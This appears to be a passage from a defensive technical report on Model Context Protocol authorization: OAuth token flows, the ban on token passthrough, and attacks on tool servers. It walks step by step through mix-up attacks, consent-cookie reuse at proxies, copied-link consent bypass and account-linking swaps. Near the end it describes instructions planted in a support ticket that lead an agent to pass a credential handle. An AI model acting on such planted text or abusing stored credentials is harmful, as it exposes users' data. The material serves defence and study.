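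The June text adds a rule for upstream services that later versions repeat. If the MCP server acts as an OAuth client of GitHub, it must use a separate token issued by GitHub's authorization server and must not forward the agent-side token. The ban on forwarding exists for several security reasons, but it also requires the two tokens to be separate, so the server's access to GitHub can outlast the agent-side token.

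The June text has no third-party flow, so it no longer requires the server to check the upstream token first, as the March text did. This matters little in practice because GitHub rejects a revoked token whenever the server tries to use it, and the agent can continue with tools that don't need GitHub.

### A complete authorization under the November 2025 text

Suppose Dana adds the company's MCP server to her agent's application for the first time. Under the November 2025 revision, the client gets from a refused request to its first tool call in these steps:

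1. The client contacts the MCP server without a token. The server refuses with the error "401 Unauthorized". Its response can include the address of the protected resource metadata, and it should list the scopes that the client needs.
2. The client downloads the metadata. If the response gave no address, the client tries two standard locations on the server's domain. The document names at least one authorization server, and the client chooses if there are several.
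3. The client downloads a second document, in which the authorization server lists its own addresses and features. Depending on the authorization server, this document follows either an OAuth standard or OpenID Connect, a sign-in standard built on OAuth, so clients must support both.
4. The client confirms that the authorization server supports Proof Key for Code Exchange (PKCE) and stops if it doesn't. It then generates a random secret, called the verifier, and computes a challenge from it: challenge = BASE64URL(SHA-256(verifier)). SHA-256 is a one-way function, so nobody can feasibly recover the verifier from the challenge.
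5. The client opens Dana's browser at the authorization server. The request includes the client's ID, the challenge, the scopes, the MCP server's address and the address to which the browser should return.
6. The client's ID is itself a web address. The authorization server downloads a document from there, checks that the ID in the document matches the address exactly, and checks that the return address is on the document's list.
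7. Dana signs in and sees a consent page with the client's name and the host to which her browser will return. She approves.
8. The authorization server sends the browser back to the client with an authorization code.
9. The client sends the code, the verifier and the MCP server's address to the authorization server, which hashes the verifier and compares the result with the challenge from step 5. If they match, it issues an access token for the MCP server, and perhaps a refresh token.
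10. The client contacts the MCP server again with the access token in a header. The server checks that the token is valid and has the right audience. After the protocol's opening handshake, the client sends its first tool call with the same token.

PKCE protects the code in step 8. Someone who intercepts it can't exchange it without the verifier.

If a token is valid but lacks the scopes a tool needs, the server should return "403 Forbidden" with the missing scopes. The client should then request a broader token and try again, no more than a few times. These scopes limit what the agent can ask the MCP server to do. If an administrator later narrows them, the server's GitHub token keeps the scopes that Dana approved at GitHub.

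#### Client ID Metadata Documents

The document in step 6 is a Client ID Metadata Document, introduced in the November revision. It must contain at least the client's ID, name and permitted return addresses. The earlier revisions recommended Dynamic Client Registration, in which a client registers with each authorization server it uses and receives an ID there. With a metadata document, the client can use an authorization server it hasn't used before without registering.

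The choice affects what an administrator can block. Under dynamic registration, each client that registers gets its own ID, as the Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes. A metadata document would normally describe an application, so every copy of the application could present the same ID, whichever agent is running in it. Blocking that ID at the authorization server would also lock out Dana's colleagues. A company that builds its own agents could avoid this by publishing a separate document for each agent.

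### How the server obtains a GitHub token

The ten steps above don't involve GitHub. They give the client a token for the MCP server, but the server may still have no credential for GitHub. The November revision added URL-mode elicitation, a standard way for the server to get one.

Elicitation is a server's request for information from the user during a job. In form mode, the client displays a form and passes the answers to the server, so the client can read them. Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2025), from the revision of 25 November 2025, prohibits servers from using forms to request passwords, API keys or access tokens. In URL mode, the server supplies a web address, and the user enters the sensitive information in a browser.

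Here is the sequence when Dana's agent asks for a GitHub issue for the first time:

1. The client calls the server's GitHub tool with the agent-side token.
2. The server has no GitHub token for Dana. It records that the request is hers and returns an error, code -32042, with a web address, an ID for the request and a short explanation.
3. The client shows Dana the full address and asks whether to open it. The client must not fetch the page in advance.
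4. Dana agrees. The client opens the page in a way that prevents both the client and the language model from reading what she sees or types.
5. The page belongs to the MCP server, which checks that the person in the browser is the person whose agent made the request. Without this check, an attacker could trick Dana into connecting her GitHub account to the attacker's identity.
6. The server sends the browser to GitHub, and Dana approves access for the MCP server.
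7. GitHub returns the browser to the server with an authorization code, which the server exchanges for GitHub tokens.
8. The server stores the tokens under Dana's identity. It may notify the client that the process is complete.
9. The client repeats the tool call. The server finds Dana's GitHub token and uses it to fetch the issue.

The same method works for an API key. The server's page shows a form, Dana types in the key, and the server stores it for later calls.

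The GitHub tokens must never pass through the client, and the server must not send them to the client afterwards. The *Elicitation* page also makes the server responsible for storing and managing them. According to the Model Context Protocol's proposal for URL mode, the purpose is to collect credentials and complete third-party authorizations without exposing sensitive data to the client.

This protects Dana's GitHub token if somebody tampers with her agent, but it also leaves the agent's side with nothing to revoke at GitHub. The client's own token stays the same throughout. When Dana agrees in step 4, the client sends the server "accept", which means only that she was willing to open the page. The notice in step 8 is optional, so if Dana's employer runs the client and a vendor runs the server, the employer's records might show that she opened a page but not that the vendor now holds a refresh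 token.

The storage arrangement also lets Dana's second agent use the GitHub access she approved for her first. In the pattern the page recommends, the server ties the tokens to the user's identity, which it should take from the agent-side authorization where possible. Any later request that the server recognizes as Dana's can use those tokens.

The server must already tie each elicitation request to both the client and the user, so it could save the client's identity with the GitHub token and refuse to use the token for other clients. Dana would have to connect GitHub once per application, but the server could then stop one application from using GitHub without affecting the others.

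### What changed in July 2026

Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the changelog for the revision of 28 July 2026, begins by listing the removal of both sessions and the opening handshake. Each request now carries its own protocol version and list of client capabilities. Dana's client can call a tool as soon as it has a token.

Elicitation changed to fit this design. The server now returns an "input required" result instead of the error in step 2, optionally with a string called `requestState`. The client repeats its original call with Dana's reply and the same string. The revision also removes the request ID and the completion notice, so the client has to retry the call to find out whether Dana has finished.

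According to Model Context Protocol's *2026 07 28 release candidate* (2026), any copy of a server can handle the repeated call because the call contains everything needed. That is true of the elicitation, but Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) keeps the earlier rule that the server stores and manages the GitHub tokens, and it notes that such a server must be "stateful". Dana's refresh token is therefore still in the server's database, even though the protocol no longer has sessions.

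The change does remove one possible cue for cleanup, since a server could previously have revoked a user's stored tokens when a session ended. A well-built server would probably not have depended on this, because the November text already prohibited servers from tying such data to a session ID alone.

The July revision also deprecates Dynamic Client Registration. Under the protocol's new policy, a deprecated feature stays in the specification for at least twelve months. Clients can still use Dynamic Client Registration with authorization servers that don't support metadata documents.

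Clients that register, either dynamically or by prior arrangement, receive credentials that identify them to the authorization server. Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) requires them to store those credentials under the identifier of the authorization server that issued them and use them only with that server. If Dana's employer replaces its authorization server, these clients have to register again, but clients with metadata documents can keep their IDs.

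All of this concerns the agent's side, and the page contains no instruction to cancel the registration at the old authorization server. The replacement also doesn't revoke anything at GitHub, and it could make the GitHub tokens harder to find. If the new authorization server identifies Dana by a different value, the MCP server may not match her to the tokens it already holds. It would then prompt her to connect GitHub again, and the old tokens would remain in storage, possibly still valid, with no agent using them.

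### Issuer checks and the Python flaw

An MCP client may deal with many authorization servers, and an attacker may control one of them. The July revision adds a defence against mix-up attacks, in which the attacker gets the client to hand over a code that an honest authorization server issued. One version works like this:

1. Dana adds an MCP server that belongs to an attacker. Its metadata points to the attacker's authorization server.
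2. The client opens her browser there. The attacker redirects the browser to her employer's authorization server, using the client's real ID and challenge.
3. Dana sees a familiar page and approves. Her employer's authorization server sends a code to the client.
4. The client has the attacker's authorization server on record for this request, so it sends the code there, together with the PKCE verifier.
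5. The attacker exchanges both at the employer's authorization server and receives a token for the company's MCP server.

PKCE doesn't help, because the client gives the attacker the verifier. The attacker can now call the company's server as Dana, and the server will carry out the attacker's requests using her stored GitHub token, which the attacker never needs to see.

The defence is for the authorization server to put its own identifier, `iss`, in the response that carries the code. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) requires clients to record the issuer they expect before they open the browser, and to complete this check before they send the code anywhere:

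| Does the authorization server advertise that it sends its identifier? | Is the identifier in the response? | What the client must do |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Compare it with the recorded issuer |
| Yes | No | Reject the response |
| No | Yes | Compare it with the recorded issuer |
| No | No | Continue |

The comparison is exact, so a difference in capitalization or a missing slash at the end counts as a mismatch. The check works only if the client recorded the right issuer from metadata it had validated.

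The last row shows a gap, because the specification currently only recommends that authorization servers send the identifier. If an authorization server doesn't send it, the client has nothing to compare. A future revision is expected to make the identifier mandatory, according to both the page and the Model Context Protocol's original proposal for the check.

Clients also have to apply the issuer check correctly. In the September 2026 flaw, the protocol's official Python software kit failed to check issuers correctly. Because developers use such kits instead of writing this code themselves, one mistake can affect many applications. Updating the kit corrects later authorizations but doesn't cancel a token an attacker has already obtained.

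### Is there any duty to revoke upstream tokens?

The authorization texts of June 2025, November 2025 and July 2026 require the MCP server to answer an invalid or expired agent-side token with a 401 error, but they do not require anyone to revoke an upstream token when the agent's authorization ends.

In the earlier example, a server complies with all three texts if it refuses the agent's calls from 09:40 but still renews its GitHub token at 09:55. It also complies if it revokes the token at 09:40.

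The best argument for an implied duty to dispose of third-party tokens comes from the 2025 *Elicitation* page, which makes the server responsible for "managing" them. Managing a credential would ordinarily include disposing of it, but the page doesn't define "managing", name an event that should lead to revocation or set a deadline, so an auditor would have little to test. The authorization texts also require secure storage and good OAuth practice, but a server can meet both requirements while holding a GitHub token that no agent uses.

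A strict rule requiring the server to revoke its downstream grants when an agent's access ends would be difficult to write. A server that validates tokens locally may get no signal that one has been revoked. Expiry is weak evidence that an agent is finished, because Dana may have closed her laptop for the weekend. If the server revoked her GitHub grant each time a token expired, she would have to approve it again on Monday, and her second agent might lose access in the middle of a job. The server would need a message that distinguishes a permanent end from a pause, and the authorization pages don't define one. They do allow optional extensions, including Enterprise-Managed Authorization, which involves the employer's identity provider.

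The specification could avoid these difficulties with a weaker rule that requires servers to let users and administrators list the upstream tokens stored for them and revoke the ones they no longer need. The authorization pages don't require this either.

MCP proxy servers, which connect many clients to a third-party API under a single OAuth identity, already have to keep part of the necessary information. To prevent attacks on consent, *Security Best Practices* requires each proxy to record which clients each user has approved. Before revoking Dana's GitHub grant, an operator could check that record for other approved clients that may depend on the grant.

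## Why may a server not forward the agent's token upstream?

If an MCP server could forward the agent's own token to the upstream service, it would have no second credential to store, and an administrator could stop the agent by cancelling one token. The MCP specification forbids this practice, called token passthrough, mainly because anyone who holds a token that works at several services can avoid the controls at some of them. The server therefore needs a second credential, which somebody also has to find and revoke.

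### Accepting the wrong token and forwarding a token

The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* uses "token passthrough" to mean that a server accepts a token without checking its audience and then forwards it unchanged. A server can have either of these faults without the other.

Suppose Dana also uses a travel-booking service that relies on the same authorization server as the MCP server. If the MCP server doesn't check a token's audience, it will accept her travel token. Someone who breaks into the travel service could use that token to call the MCP server as Dana. The server might then fetch her GitHub issues with its own GitHub credential, so the attack could succeed even though the server never forwards a token.

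A server can also check the agent's token correctly and then forward it. The upstream service then receives a token meant for a different service, and may accept it on the assumption that the MCP server has already checked it.

### The same request with two tokens and with one

GitHub issues its own tokens and would reject one from Dana's employer. Passthrough of an employer's token needs an upstream service that trusts the same issuer. Suppose the employer also runs a billing service, and Dana's agent has to look up a customer's invoice there. The employer's authorization server could issue these two tokens:

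| Field | Agent-side token | Billing token |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer (`iss`) | `employer-login` | `employer-login` |
| Audience (`aud`) | `support-mcp` | `billing-api` |
| User (`sub`) | `dana` | `dana` |
| Client that requested the token (`client_id`) | `support-agent` | `support-mcp` |
| Scope (`scope`) | `invoices:read notes:write` | `invoices:read` |

The short names stand in for the full web addresses that a real deployment would use.

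With separate tokens, the request works like this:

1. The client sends the tool call with the agent-side token. The MCP server finds `support-mcp` in the audience field and accepts the call.
2. The MCP server sends its own request to the billing service with the billing token.
3. The billing service finds `billing-api` in the audience field, checks the scope and returns the invoice.

Under passthrough, the MCP server puts the agent-side token in its request to the billing service. Only the token's audience is wrong. Its signature is valid, the billing service trusts its issuer, and its scope includes `invoices:read`. The billing service therefore returns the invoice unless it checks the audience, in which case it refuses the request.

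A developer who wants passthrough to work reliably therefore has to use a token with a different audience. The table shows the possibilities:

| Audience of the forwarded token | Should the MCP server accept it? | Result if the billing service checks audiences | Result if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| `support-mcp` | Yes | Refused | Accepted |
| `billing-api` | No | Accepted | Accepted |
| Both | Yes | Accepted | Accepted |

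Forwarding breaks the MCP rule in every row. With an outside service such as GitHub, the client would have to obtain a GitHub token and give it to the MCP server. GitHub's audience check would succeed because the token was issued for GitHub.

A client can't always tell which services its token is valid for. It can use resource indicators to request a token for `support-mcp`, but the standard doesn't require the authorization server to confirm the audience in its reply. The draft *Resource Token Response Parameter* (2025) points out this gap. If the authorization server issues a token for both services, the MCP server's audience check will pass. Some MCP servers may not check the audience at all. WorkOS (2026), a company that sells sign-in software, says audience validation is still widely omitted.

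### What the logs contain

The choice between one token and two also affects what an investigator can learn afterwards.

| Log | Passthrough | Separate tokens |
|---|---|---|
| MCP server | Dana and `support-agent`, if the server can read the token | Dana and `support-agent` |
| Billing service | Dana and `support-agent`; the MCP server appears only as a network address, if at all | Dana and `support-mcp` |

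Under passthrough, the request appears in the billing log as coming from the agent's client, although the MCP server sent it. If a bug in the MCP server caused thousands of strange requests, the billing team might investigate the client first. The MCP server's own log can be worse, because the server may be unable to read a forwarded GitHub token and so can't tell one client from another.

With passthrough, the billing log identifies the agent, an advantage that *Security Best Practices* doesn't mention. With separate tokens, the log shows only the MCP server and Dana, so an investigator has to match the two logs by time or request number to find out which of her agents was responsible.

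### The reasons for the ban

The strongest reason is that the agent could bypass the MCP server. Suppose the server allows ten invoice lookups a minute and blocks searches across all customers. If the agent's token also works at the billing service, the agent can avoid both limits by calling that service directly. It can then download every invoice that Dana is allowed to read and the token's scope covers.

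If several services accept the same token, an attacker who breaks into one of them can steal the token and use it at the others. The IETF's security guidance for OAuth also describes an attacker who sets up a counterfeit server so that clients will send it tokens that work elsewhere. This threatens clients that learn a server's address while running, instead of having it fixed by their developers. MCP clients usually work this way, since people add new servers to them. A token sent to the counterfeit server is useless at the real one if each token's audience is the exact address to which the client sends it and the real server checks the audience.

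An MCP server that forwards tokens without checking them can also help a thief who already has a billing token. The thief sends the token through the MCP server, so the billing service receives the request from a familiar address.

The last reason in *Security Best Practices* is that a server that only relays requests today may later need rate limits or approval steps. If every client already has a token that works at the billing service, clients can avoid these controls by calling billing directly. This is a sensible design argument, but the problem it raises is an inconvenience, unlike the attacks described in the other reasons.

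If the token's audience is only `support-mcp`, a billing service that checks audiences refuses it, which prevents the bypass, the misleading billing log and the reuse of stolen tokens. If the audience also includes `billing-api`, the token passes the check and all three problems remain. Whether a thief can use the MCP server as a relay depends first on the MCP server's own check. An MCP server usually can't find out how carefully an upstream service checks tokens, which is a good argument for a rule against forwarding that has no exceptions.

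The IETF also recommends tokens that are tied to a key the client holds. The client has to prove with each request that it has the key. An MCP server without the key couldn't use such a token at an upstream service that requires this proof.

### What the ban costs when someone revokes an agent

A forwarded token is one credential from one issuer. Suppose an administrator cancels the agent-side token at 09:00, 40 minutes before it expires, while the MCP server is in the middle of a job that reads hundreds of invoices. Under passthrough, the result depends on whether each service asks the authorization server about the token's status or only validates it locally:

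| Who asks the authorization server? | New calls from the agent | The job already running |
|---|---|---|
| Both services | Fail at once | Fails at its next request to billing |
| Only the MCP server | Fail at the MCP server, but direct calls to billing work until 09:40 | Continues until 09:40 |
| Only the billing service | Reach the MCP server but return no invoices | Fails at its next request to billing |
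| Neither | Work until 09:40 | Continues until 09:40 |

In the best case, one cancellation stops both the agent and the work it left behind. The case in the bottom row may be common, though, because many commercial OAuth products issue tokens that a service can validate without contacting the authorization server, according to *OAuth 2.0 Access Token JWT Profile* (Bertocci, 2021). Even then, all access through this token ends at 09:40, because the MCP server has no refresh token to renew it.

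With separate tokens, cancelling the agent-side token doesn't stop the job, because the MCP server still has its billing token. The same authorization server issued both tokens in this example, so one administrator could cancel both, but only if they know the billing token exists.

Passthrough also makes it possible to cancel one agent's token without stopping Dana's other agent, whereas both agents depend on any grant that the MCP server stores for her.

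These advantages mostly disappear when the upstream service belongs to another company. To use passthrough with GitHub, the agent's client would need to hold a GitHub token. Disabling the agent's account at the employer wouldn't cancel that token, so the agent could keep calling GitHub directly. The ban makes revocation safer for outside services because, although the MCP server's GitHub token also survives, the agent doesn't have a copy.

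### The developers' objection

Many company systems need to identify the person making a request. A billing service may show Dana only the customers in her region, and it can't do this if every request comes from one shared account.

The developer peteski22 argues in *MCP's Identity Crisis* that the protocol banned the usual way of passing on a user's identity without providing a standard replacement. As a result, developers give each running copy of a server a fixed key. The essay's examples are the official servers for GitHub, Grafana (a monitoring product) and Stripe (a payment service), which all take a key or token when they start. Each copy then acts for one identity, so a company with 500 users needs 500 copies or one shared account.

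The essay appeared while URL-mode elicitation, in which the user approves access in a browser, was still a draft. peteski22 objects that a scheduled job has nobody to open the browser, and that many companies block their staff and internal servers from reaching outside sign-in pages. Each MCP server would also have to run its own OAuth client, with secure storage and token renewal, which is a lot of work for a protocol meant to be simple.

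The examples are weaker evidence than the argument. In all three, the user starts the server with a key, and the specification tells local servers to take credentials from their environment. The GitHub and GitLab samples that spread the use of personal access tokens also came before the June 2025 rule. The ban may discourage some developers from moving to something better, but it can't have caused most of the static keys that researchers counted in 2025.

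A clearer case is Apollo's MCP server for companies whose APIs use the query language GraphQL. As of February 2026, it forwarded the client's OAuth token upstream. On its *Limitations* page, Apollo explained that its customers' APIs often read the original token to identify the user and to keep different customers' data apart. It acknowledged that forwarding the token conflicts with the specification and noted that a proper audience check upstream should stop misuse. But its suggested workaround includes issuing tokens with audiences for both the MCP server and the API. Such a token passes the audience check, so the client can bypass the MCP server.

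peteski22 proposes "validated passthrough", in which the MCP server checks the token's issuer, expiry time and audience before forwarding it. The expected audience is the upstream API, so this is the `billing-api` row in the earlier table. According to the essay, API gateways from Amazon, Google and Microsoft already work this way. The comparison is fair for a gateway in front of a company's own API, because the company can block any request that doesn't come through the gateway. The agent then can't use its token to go around it. Dana's employer could do the same with its billing service, but it can't make GitHub refuse direct calls.

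The essay also suggests a new field, `upstream_identity`, in which the client would send a second token meant for the upstream service, so that each token would have the right audience. But the agent's side would still hold a credential that works upstream, and the Model Context Protocol's authorization page of 28 July 2026 says servers must not "accept or transit any other tokens".

Finally, peteski22 asks why anyone would trust an MCP server with a user's confidential data but not with a short-lived token. The specification bans forwarding mainly to limit what clients and thieves can do with a token that several services accept. The question is a good reply to the claim that servers can't be trusted with tokens, but the specification doesn't make that claim, and a compliant server also holds an upstream credential, often a longer-lived one.

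None of the six authorization changes in the July 2026 MCP revision standardizes how a server passes a user's identity upstream. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) describes the changes, which cover such things as issuer checks, client credentials and refresh tokens.

### Token exchange as a replacement

Token exchange, an existing OAuth standard, meets much of the objection. The MCP server sends the agent-side token to the authorization server and receives a different token for the billing service, with Dana still as the user. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, gives almost this case as its main example, with a new token that lasts one minute. Nobody has to open a browser, the billing service can apply Dana's permissions, and the agent never gets a token that works there. Apollo listed token exchange among its planned solutions.

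The new token can also record who is acting for Dana, including earlier parties in the chain, so the billing log could show both the MCP server and the agent. Under the standard, the billing service may base its access decisions on the token's main fields, such as the user and scope, and on the current actor, here the MCP server. Earlier actors are listed only for information, so the billing service couldn't block one agent based on an earlier entry.

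Token exchange doesn't restore the ability to end all access with one revocation. Jones and colleagues specify that the exchange creates no tight link between the old token and the new one, and that whether revoking one also revokes the other depends on the system. This hardly matters if the new token expires after a minute. But the authorization server may also issue a refresh token for work that continues without the user, which again gives the MCP server a lasting credential.

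The larger limitation is that the upstream service must either trust the employer's authorization server or have one of its own that accepts the employer's tokens in exchange. Dana's employer can arrange this for its own billing service, but not for a CRM vendor that accepts only its own tokens or a service that supports only API keys. The January 2020 announcement of the standard, *The OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange specification is now RFC 8693*, listed Box, Microsoft, Red Hat and Salesforce among the companies already using token exchange. But a company can exchange tokens among its own services without accepting any from a customer's authorization server.

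If the CRM vendor offers no exchange, Dana can still approve access in her browser, and the MCP server will store a grant for her. A nightly job that serves the whole support team has no such user to approve access, so the employer would probably have to give it a shared service account.

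## How can a server be made to act for the wrong party?

A tool server that stores upstream credentials can use them for anyone whose requests it accepts, including people who could not have obtained those credentials themselves. Computer scientists call a program misused this way a confused deputy. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) illustrates the problem with an incident from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers.

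Tymshare's customers used a compiler that could save debugging information to a file they named. Tymshare wanted statistics on how people used the programming language, so it gave the compiler permission to write to files in the compiler's own directory, which also held the company's billing records. A customer learned the name of the billing file and entered it as the place to save the debugging information. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write there, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

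Hardy doesn't blame the code that saved the debugging information, which had been correct until Tymshare gave the compiler its extra permission. Blocking particular file names wouldn't have worked well, because the directory held other sensitive files and some people had good reasons to write there. The compiler had authority from both the customer and Tymshare, and it couldn't specify which to use for a given file.

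An MCP server is a deputy, meaning a program that has its own authority and carries out requests for others who may lack it. Its GitHub credential corresponds to the compiler's permission, and the details in a tool call correspond to the file name. An attacker can exploit this while a user is approving access, while the server is storing a new upstream token, or later through ordinary tool calls.

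### Consent reuse at a proxy server

An MCP proxy server uses a single OAuth identity upstream for all its MCP clients. Vendors often build proxies because MCP clients are designed to register themselves automatically, which most companies' authorization servers don't allow. Obsidian Security's *When MCP Meets OAuth* reports that only 27 of 660 authorization servers (4%) supported this dynamic registration. The proxy instead registers MCP clients and issues tokens to them, while its operator registers the proxy once, by hand, with the vendor's authorization server under a fixed client ID.

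Suppose the vendor of Dana's CRM runs such a proxy. When Dana connects her agent, she lets `mcp-proxy` use her account by approving it on the CRM's consent page. The CRM's authorization server then sets a cookie in her browser so that she won't have to approve it again. The cookie records her consent to `mcp-proxy` and can't record consent to her agent alone, because the CRM has no information about the clients behind the proxy.

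An attacker can use that consent as follows:

1. The attacker registers a new client with the proxy and gives a return address on the attacker's own website.
2. The attacker sends Dana a link that starts an authorization for this client.
3. Dana clicks the link. The proxy sends her browser to the CRM's authorization server with the client ID `mcp-proxy`.
4. The authorization server finds the cookie, skips the consent page and sends the browser back to the proxy with a code.
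5. The proxy exchanges that code for a CRM token. It then creates an authorization code of its own and sends it to the new client's return address, which belongs to the attacker.
6. The attacker exchanges the proxy's code for an agent-side token and can now call the proxy's tools as Dana.

Dana sees no prompt after she clicks. PKCE doesn't help, because the attacker started the authorization and has the right verifier. Secure storage doesn't help either, because the CRM token never leaves the proxy.

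The Model Context Protocol's current *Security Best Practices* lists four conditions that must all be present for this attack:

| Condition | Why the attack needs it |
|---|---|
| The proxy uses one fixed client ID at the upstream authorization server | Consent for one MCP client then covers all of them |
| MCP clients can register dynamically with the proxy | The attacker can add a client without anyone reviewing it |
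| The upstream authorization server sets a consent cookie after the first approval | The user's next visit skips the consent page |
| The proxy doesn't obtain consent for each client before it forwards the user | No other page shows the user that a new client is asking |

A proxy can lack some of these conditions and still be vulnerable to a close variant of the attack. At one company that Obsidian Security doesn't name, the authorization server treated the proxy as a trusted application and didn't require consent, so the attacker didn't need a cookie from an earlier approval. That proxy also put the client's return address in a part of the link that anyone could edit, so the attacker didn't need to register a client.

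The July 2026 revision deprecates dynamic registration, but the attack still works against proxies that support it. Client ID Metadata Documents don't require registration, so they could make many proxies unnecessary, but only 3 of 78 MCP authorization servers supported them when Obsidian checked. A proxy that accepts metadata documents from any website would still need its own consent page, because an attacker can publish one of these documents too.

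#### How a proxy can prevent it

**Per-client consent.** The proxy must show Dana its own consent page before it sends her to the CRM, unless she has already approved that client. The page must name the client, list the CRM permissions it requests and show the return address. The return address is the most useful of these, because an attacker can register a client under any name but needs an address they control. Obsidian found that some servers showed neither the name nor the address, which makes it easy for users to approve a request without understanding it.

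**Exact redirect matching** prevents an attacker from misusing the consent record. An attacker could use the ID of a client that Dana has already approved, so that no consent page appears, and change only the return address. The proxy must therefore compare the address in each request with the registered one, character by character. A looser rule, such as checking only how the address begins, might accept `https://agent.example.attacker.net` in place of `https://agent.example`. Exact matching doesn't stop an attacker from registering a new client with a malicious address, but some proxies also restrict which addresses clients can register, for example to the user's own machine and a list of approved domains.

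OAuth requests can carry a random value called `state`, which the authorization server returns along with the code. A proxy needs to wait until the user has approved the client before setting `state`, because Obsidian found a way around the consent page. The attacker starts an authorization in their own browser, approves their own client on the proxy's consent page, and copies the resulting link to the CRM. When Dana opens the link, she reaches the CRM without seeing the proxy's page. The CRM recognizes `mcp-proxy` and doesn't ask for consent, and the proxy sends its code to the attacker's client.

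To prevent this, the proxy has to confirm that the browser returning from the CRM is the one that approved the client. After the user approves, the proxy generates a `state` value, saves it in a cookie or a session linked to that browser, then redirects the browser to the CRM. When a browser returns, the proxy compares the `state` it brings back with the saved value. In the attack, the saved value is linked to the attacker's browser, so the comparison fails in Dana's.

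The timing matters because a cookie that the proxy sets when the consent page loads shows only that a browser opened the page. The proxy also has to delete each value after one use and make it expire quickly, for example after ten minutes.

This check fails if an attacker can plant a cookie in Dana's browser. Obsidian gave the example of the website builder Wix, whose MCP server used a consent cookie that wasn't tied to any user. An attacker who controlled a subdomain of `wix.com` could therefore have copied their own cookie into a victim's browser. The researchers only simulated control of a subdomain on their own machine, so they showed a weakness in the cookie but not a complete attack on Wix users. The defence is to begin the cookie's name with `__Host-`, which makes browsers accept the cookie only from the exact host that uses it.

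Square, the payments company, had a consent page at its proxy but was still vulnerable to the copied-link attack. Obsidian's researchers approved a test client themselves, then opened the copied link as a user who had previously connected to Square's MCP server. One click gave them a token they could use to access merchant profiles, transaction histories and bank account details. Obsidian reported its findings to Square and other companies in July and August 2025, and says the vendors fixed the flaws in late September. The MCP project added guidance on these risks to its security page in the 25 November 2025 revision.

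### Account linking to the wrong user

An attacker can also use their own identity at the tool server and get the server to store another person's upstream token under it. The Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* page (25 November 2025 revision) illustrates this with Alice, the attacker, and Bob, both legitimate users of the same MCP server. In URL-mode elicitation, the server requests upstream access by giving the user a link to open in a browser, and Alice can send her link to Bob.

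1. Alice's agent calls a GitHub tool. The server has no GitHub token for Alice, so it records a request under her identity and returns a link.
2. Alice sends the link to Bob, perhaps with a message that his GitHub connection has expired.
3. Bob opens the link. GitHub asks him whether the MCP server may use his account. He knows the server and approves.
4. GitHub sends Bob's browser back to the server with a code. The server matches the code to the pending request, which is Alice's.
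5. The server exchanges the code for Bob's GitHub tokens and stores them under Alice's identity.

From then on, Alice's agent can read Bob's private repositories through the server. GitHub's logs would show Bob's account and the MCP server, but not Alice. Bob wrongly assumed that the connection would be his, and a consent page that names the application wouldn't have warned him, because he approved the right application on GitHub's real website.

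The server can prevent the swap by checking that the person who opens the link is the person whose agent requested it. The link should lead first to a page on the server's own domain. That page requires the visitor to be signed in and compares two user identifiers. One comes from the visitor's browser session, and the other is the subject (`sub`) of the agent-side token that started the request. The server continues to GitHub only if

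sub(browser session) = sub(agent-side token)

When Bob opens Alice's link, the first value is `bob` and the second is `alice`, so the server stops before GitHub prompts him. The specification requires a method that still works if the attacker edits the link, so a username in the link isn't sufficient evidence. If users can't reach a server through a browser session, the server needs another way to identify them.

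The check compares accounts, so it can't distinguish between members of a support team who share one sign-in. It would also pass if an attacker signed Bob's browser in to Alice's account. And it doesn't control which GitHub account Bob connects, so if he is signed in to his personal account, he may connect that one to his work agent by accident.

The specification gives no real incident of this kind, but the attack requires only a valid user account and one persuasive message.

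### Misuse through permitted tool calls

Sometimes a server will carry out a harmful request as an ordinary tool call, so an attacker doesn't need to interfere with consent.

#### Shared accounts

Suppose Dana is allowed to see only customers in her region. If the MCP server uses a shared service account for the CRM, her agent can also read the files of customers in other regions, unless the server itself checks her region.

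*Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes real servers with this design. Some servers for the messaging service Slack and for Amazon's cloud cost data signed in with a powerful credential at startup and used it for every later call, whoever made it. Anyone who could call the Slack server could read and post messages through that account. Slack would receive a valid credential each time and couldn't distinguish these requests from legitimate ones.

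The researchers also examined the source code of 6,137 MCP servers. Their software traced each tool's code from the incoming call to any sensitive operation, such as running a command or contacting another service, and looked for a check on the caller. Where the code had some authorization logic with an unclear effect, they ran the tool to see whether the call succeeded. They classed 2,846 servers, or 46.4%, as vulnerable. Some had no check, and others checked once and then treated every later call as authorized.

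That figure shows how often the code lacks the check. The share of servers that an outsider could exploit is probably lower, because the sample includes local servers that communicate only with an application on the same machine, where a missing check on the caller may do little harm. The paper's breakdown also lists 2,554 servers as secure, which leaves 737 in neither group. Huang and colleagues don't consider the missing check a flaw in MCP itself. The protocol lets a server reuse an authorization but doesn't specify whose calls that authorization should cover.

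#### Missing per-user checks

A server meant to keep each user's data separate can still show one user's data to another. The work management company Asana introduced an MCP server at the beginning of May 2025. On 4 June it found a bug that could have shown some customers' data to users in other organizations, and it took the server offline. In a notice to customers quoted by UpGuard (2025), Asana said the exposure was limited to the types of data that the other user's permissions covered, such as projects and tasks. No outside attacker caused the incident. The symptoms suggest that a check on the user or organization was missing or wrong, but Asana didn't publish details of the coding error.

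The July 2026 revision has no protocol sessions, so a server that needs to remember something between calls can create a handle, an identifier that the agent sends back with later calls. If Dana's agent drafts a change to 400 customer records, the server might return a handle for the draft. As with a task ID, another user who obtains the handle could misuse it if the server doesn't check whose it is.

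Kale (2026) argues in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* that attackers could obtain or insert handles through text that an agent reads, such as a support ticket. He calls such a handle "a valid credential", but that is true only of servers that break the Model Context Protocol's rule against treating possession of a handle as authentication. The page that sets this rule also recommends storing each handle with the user's ID, taken from the verified token, and refusing it from anyone else. A server that does this will reject a handle from Dana's draft if another user sends it, and a handle that an attacker planted in a ticket if Dana's agent sends it.

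This rule is the opposite of Hardy's solution to the compiler problem, which was to use capabilities, references that both identify a file and give permission to use it. The customer would have had to supply a capability for the billing file, and didn't have one. An operating system can control how programs obtain and pass on capabilities, but an MCP handle is a string of text that passes through a model's conversation and can easily end up in a log or a message, so holding one is much weaker evidence of permission.

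#### Instructions in what the agent reads

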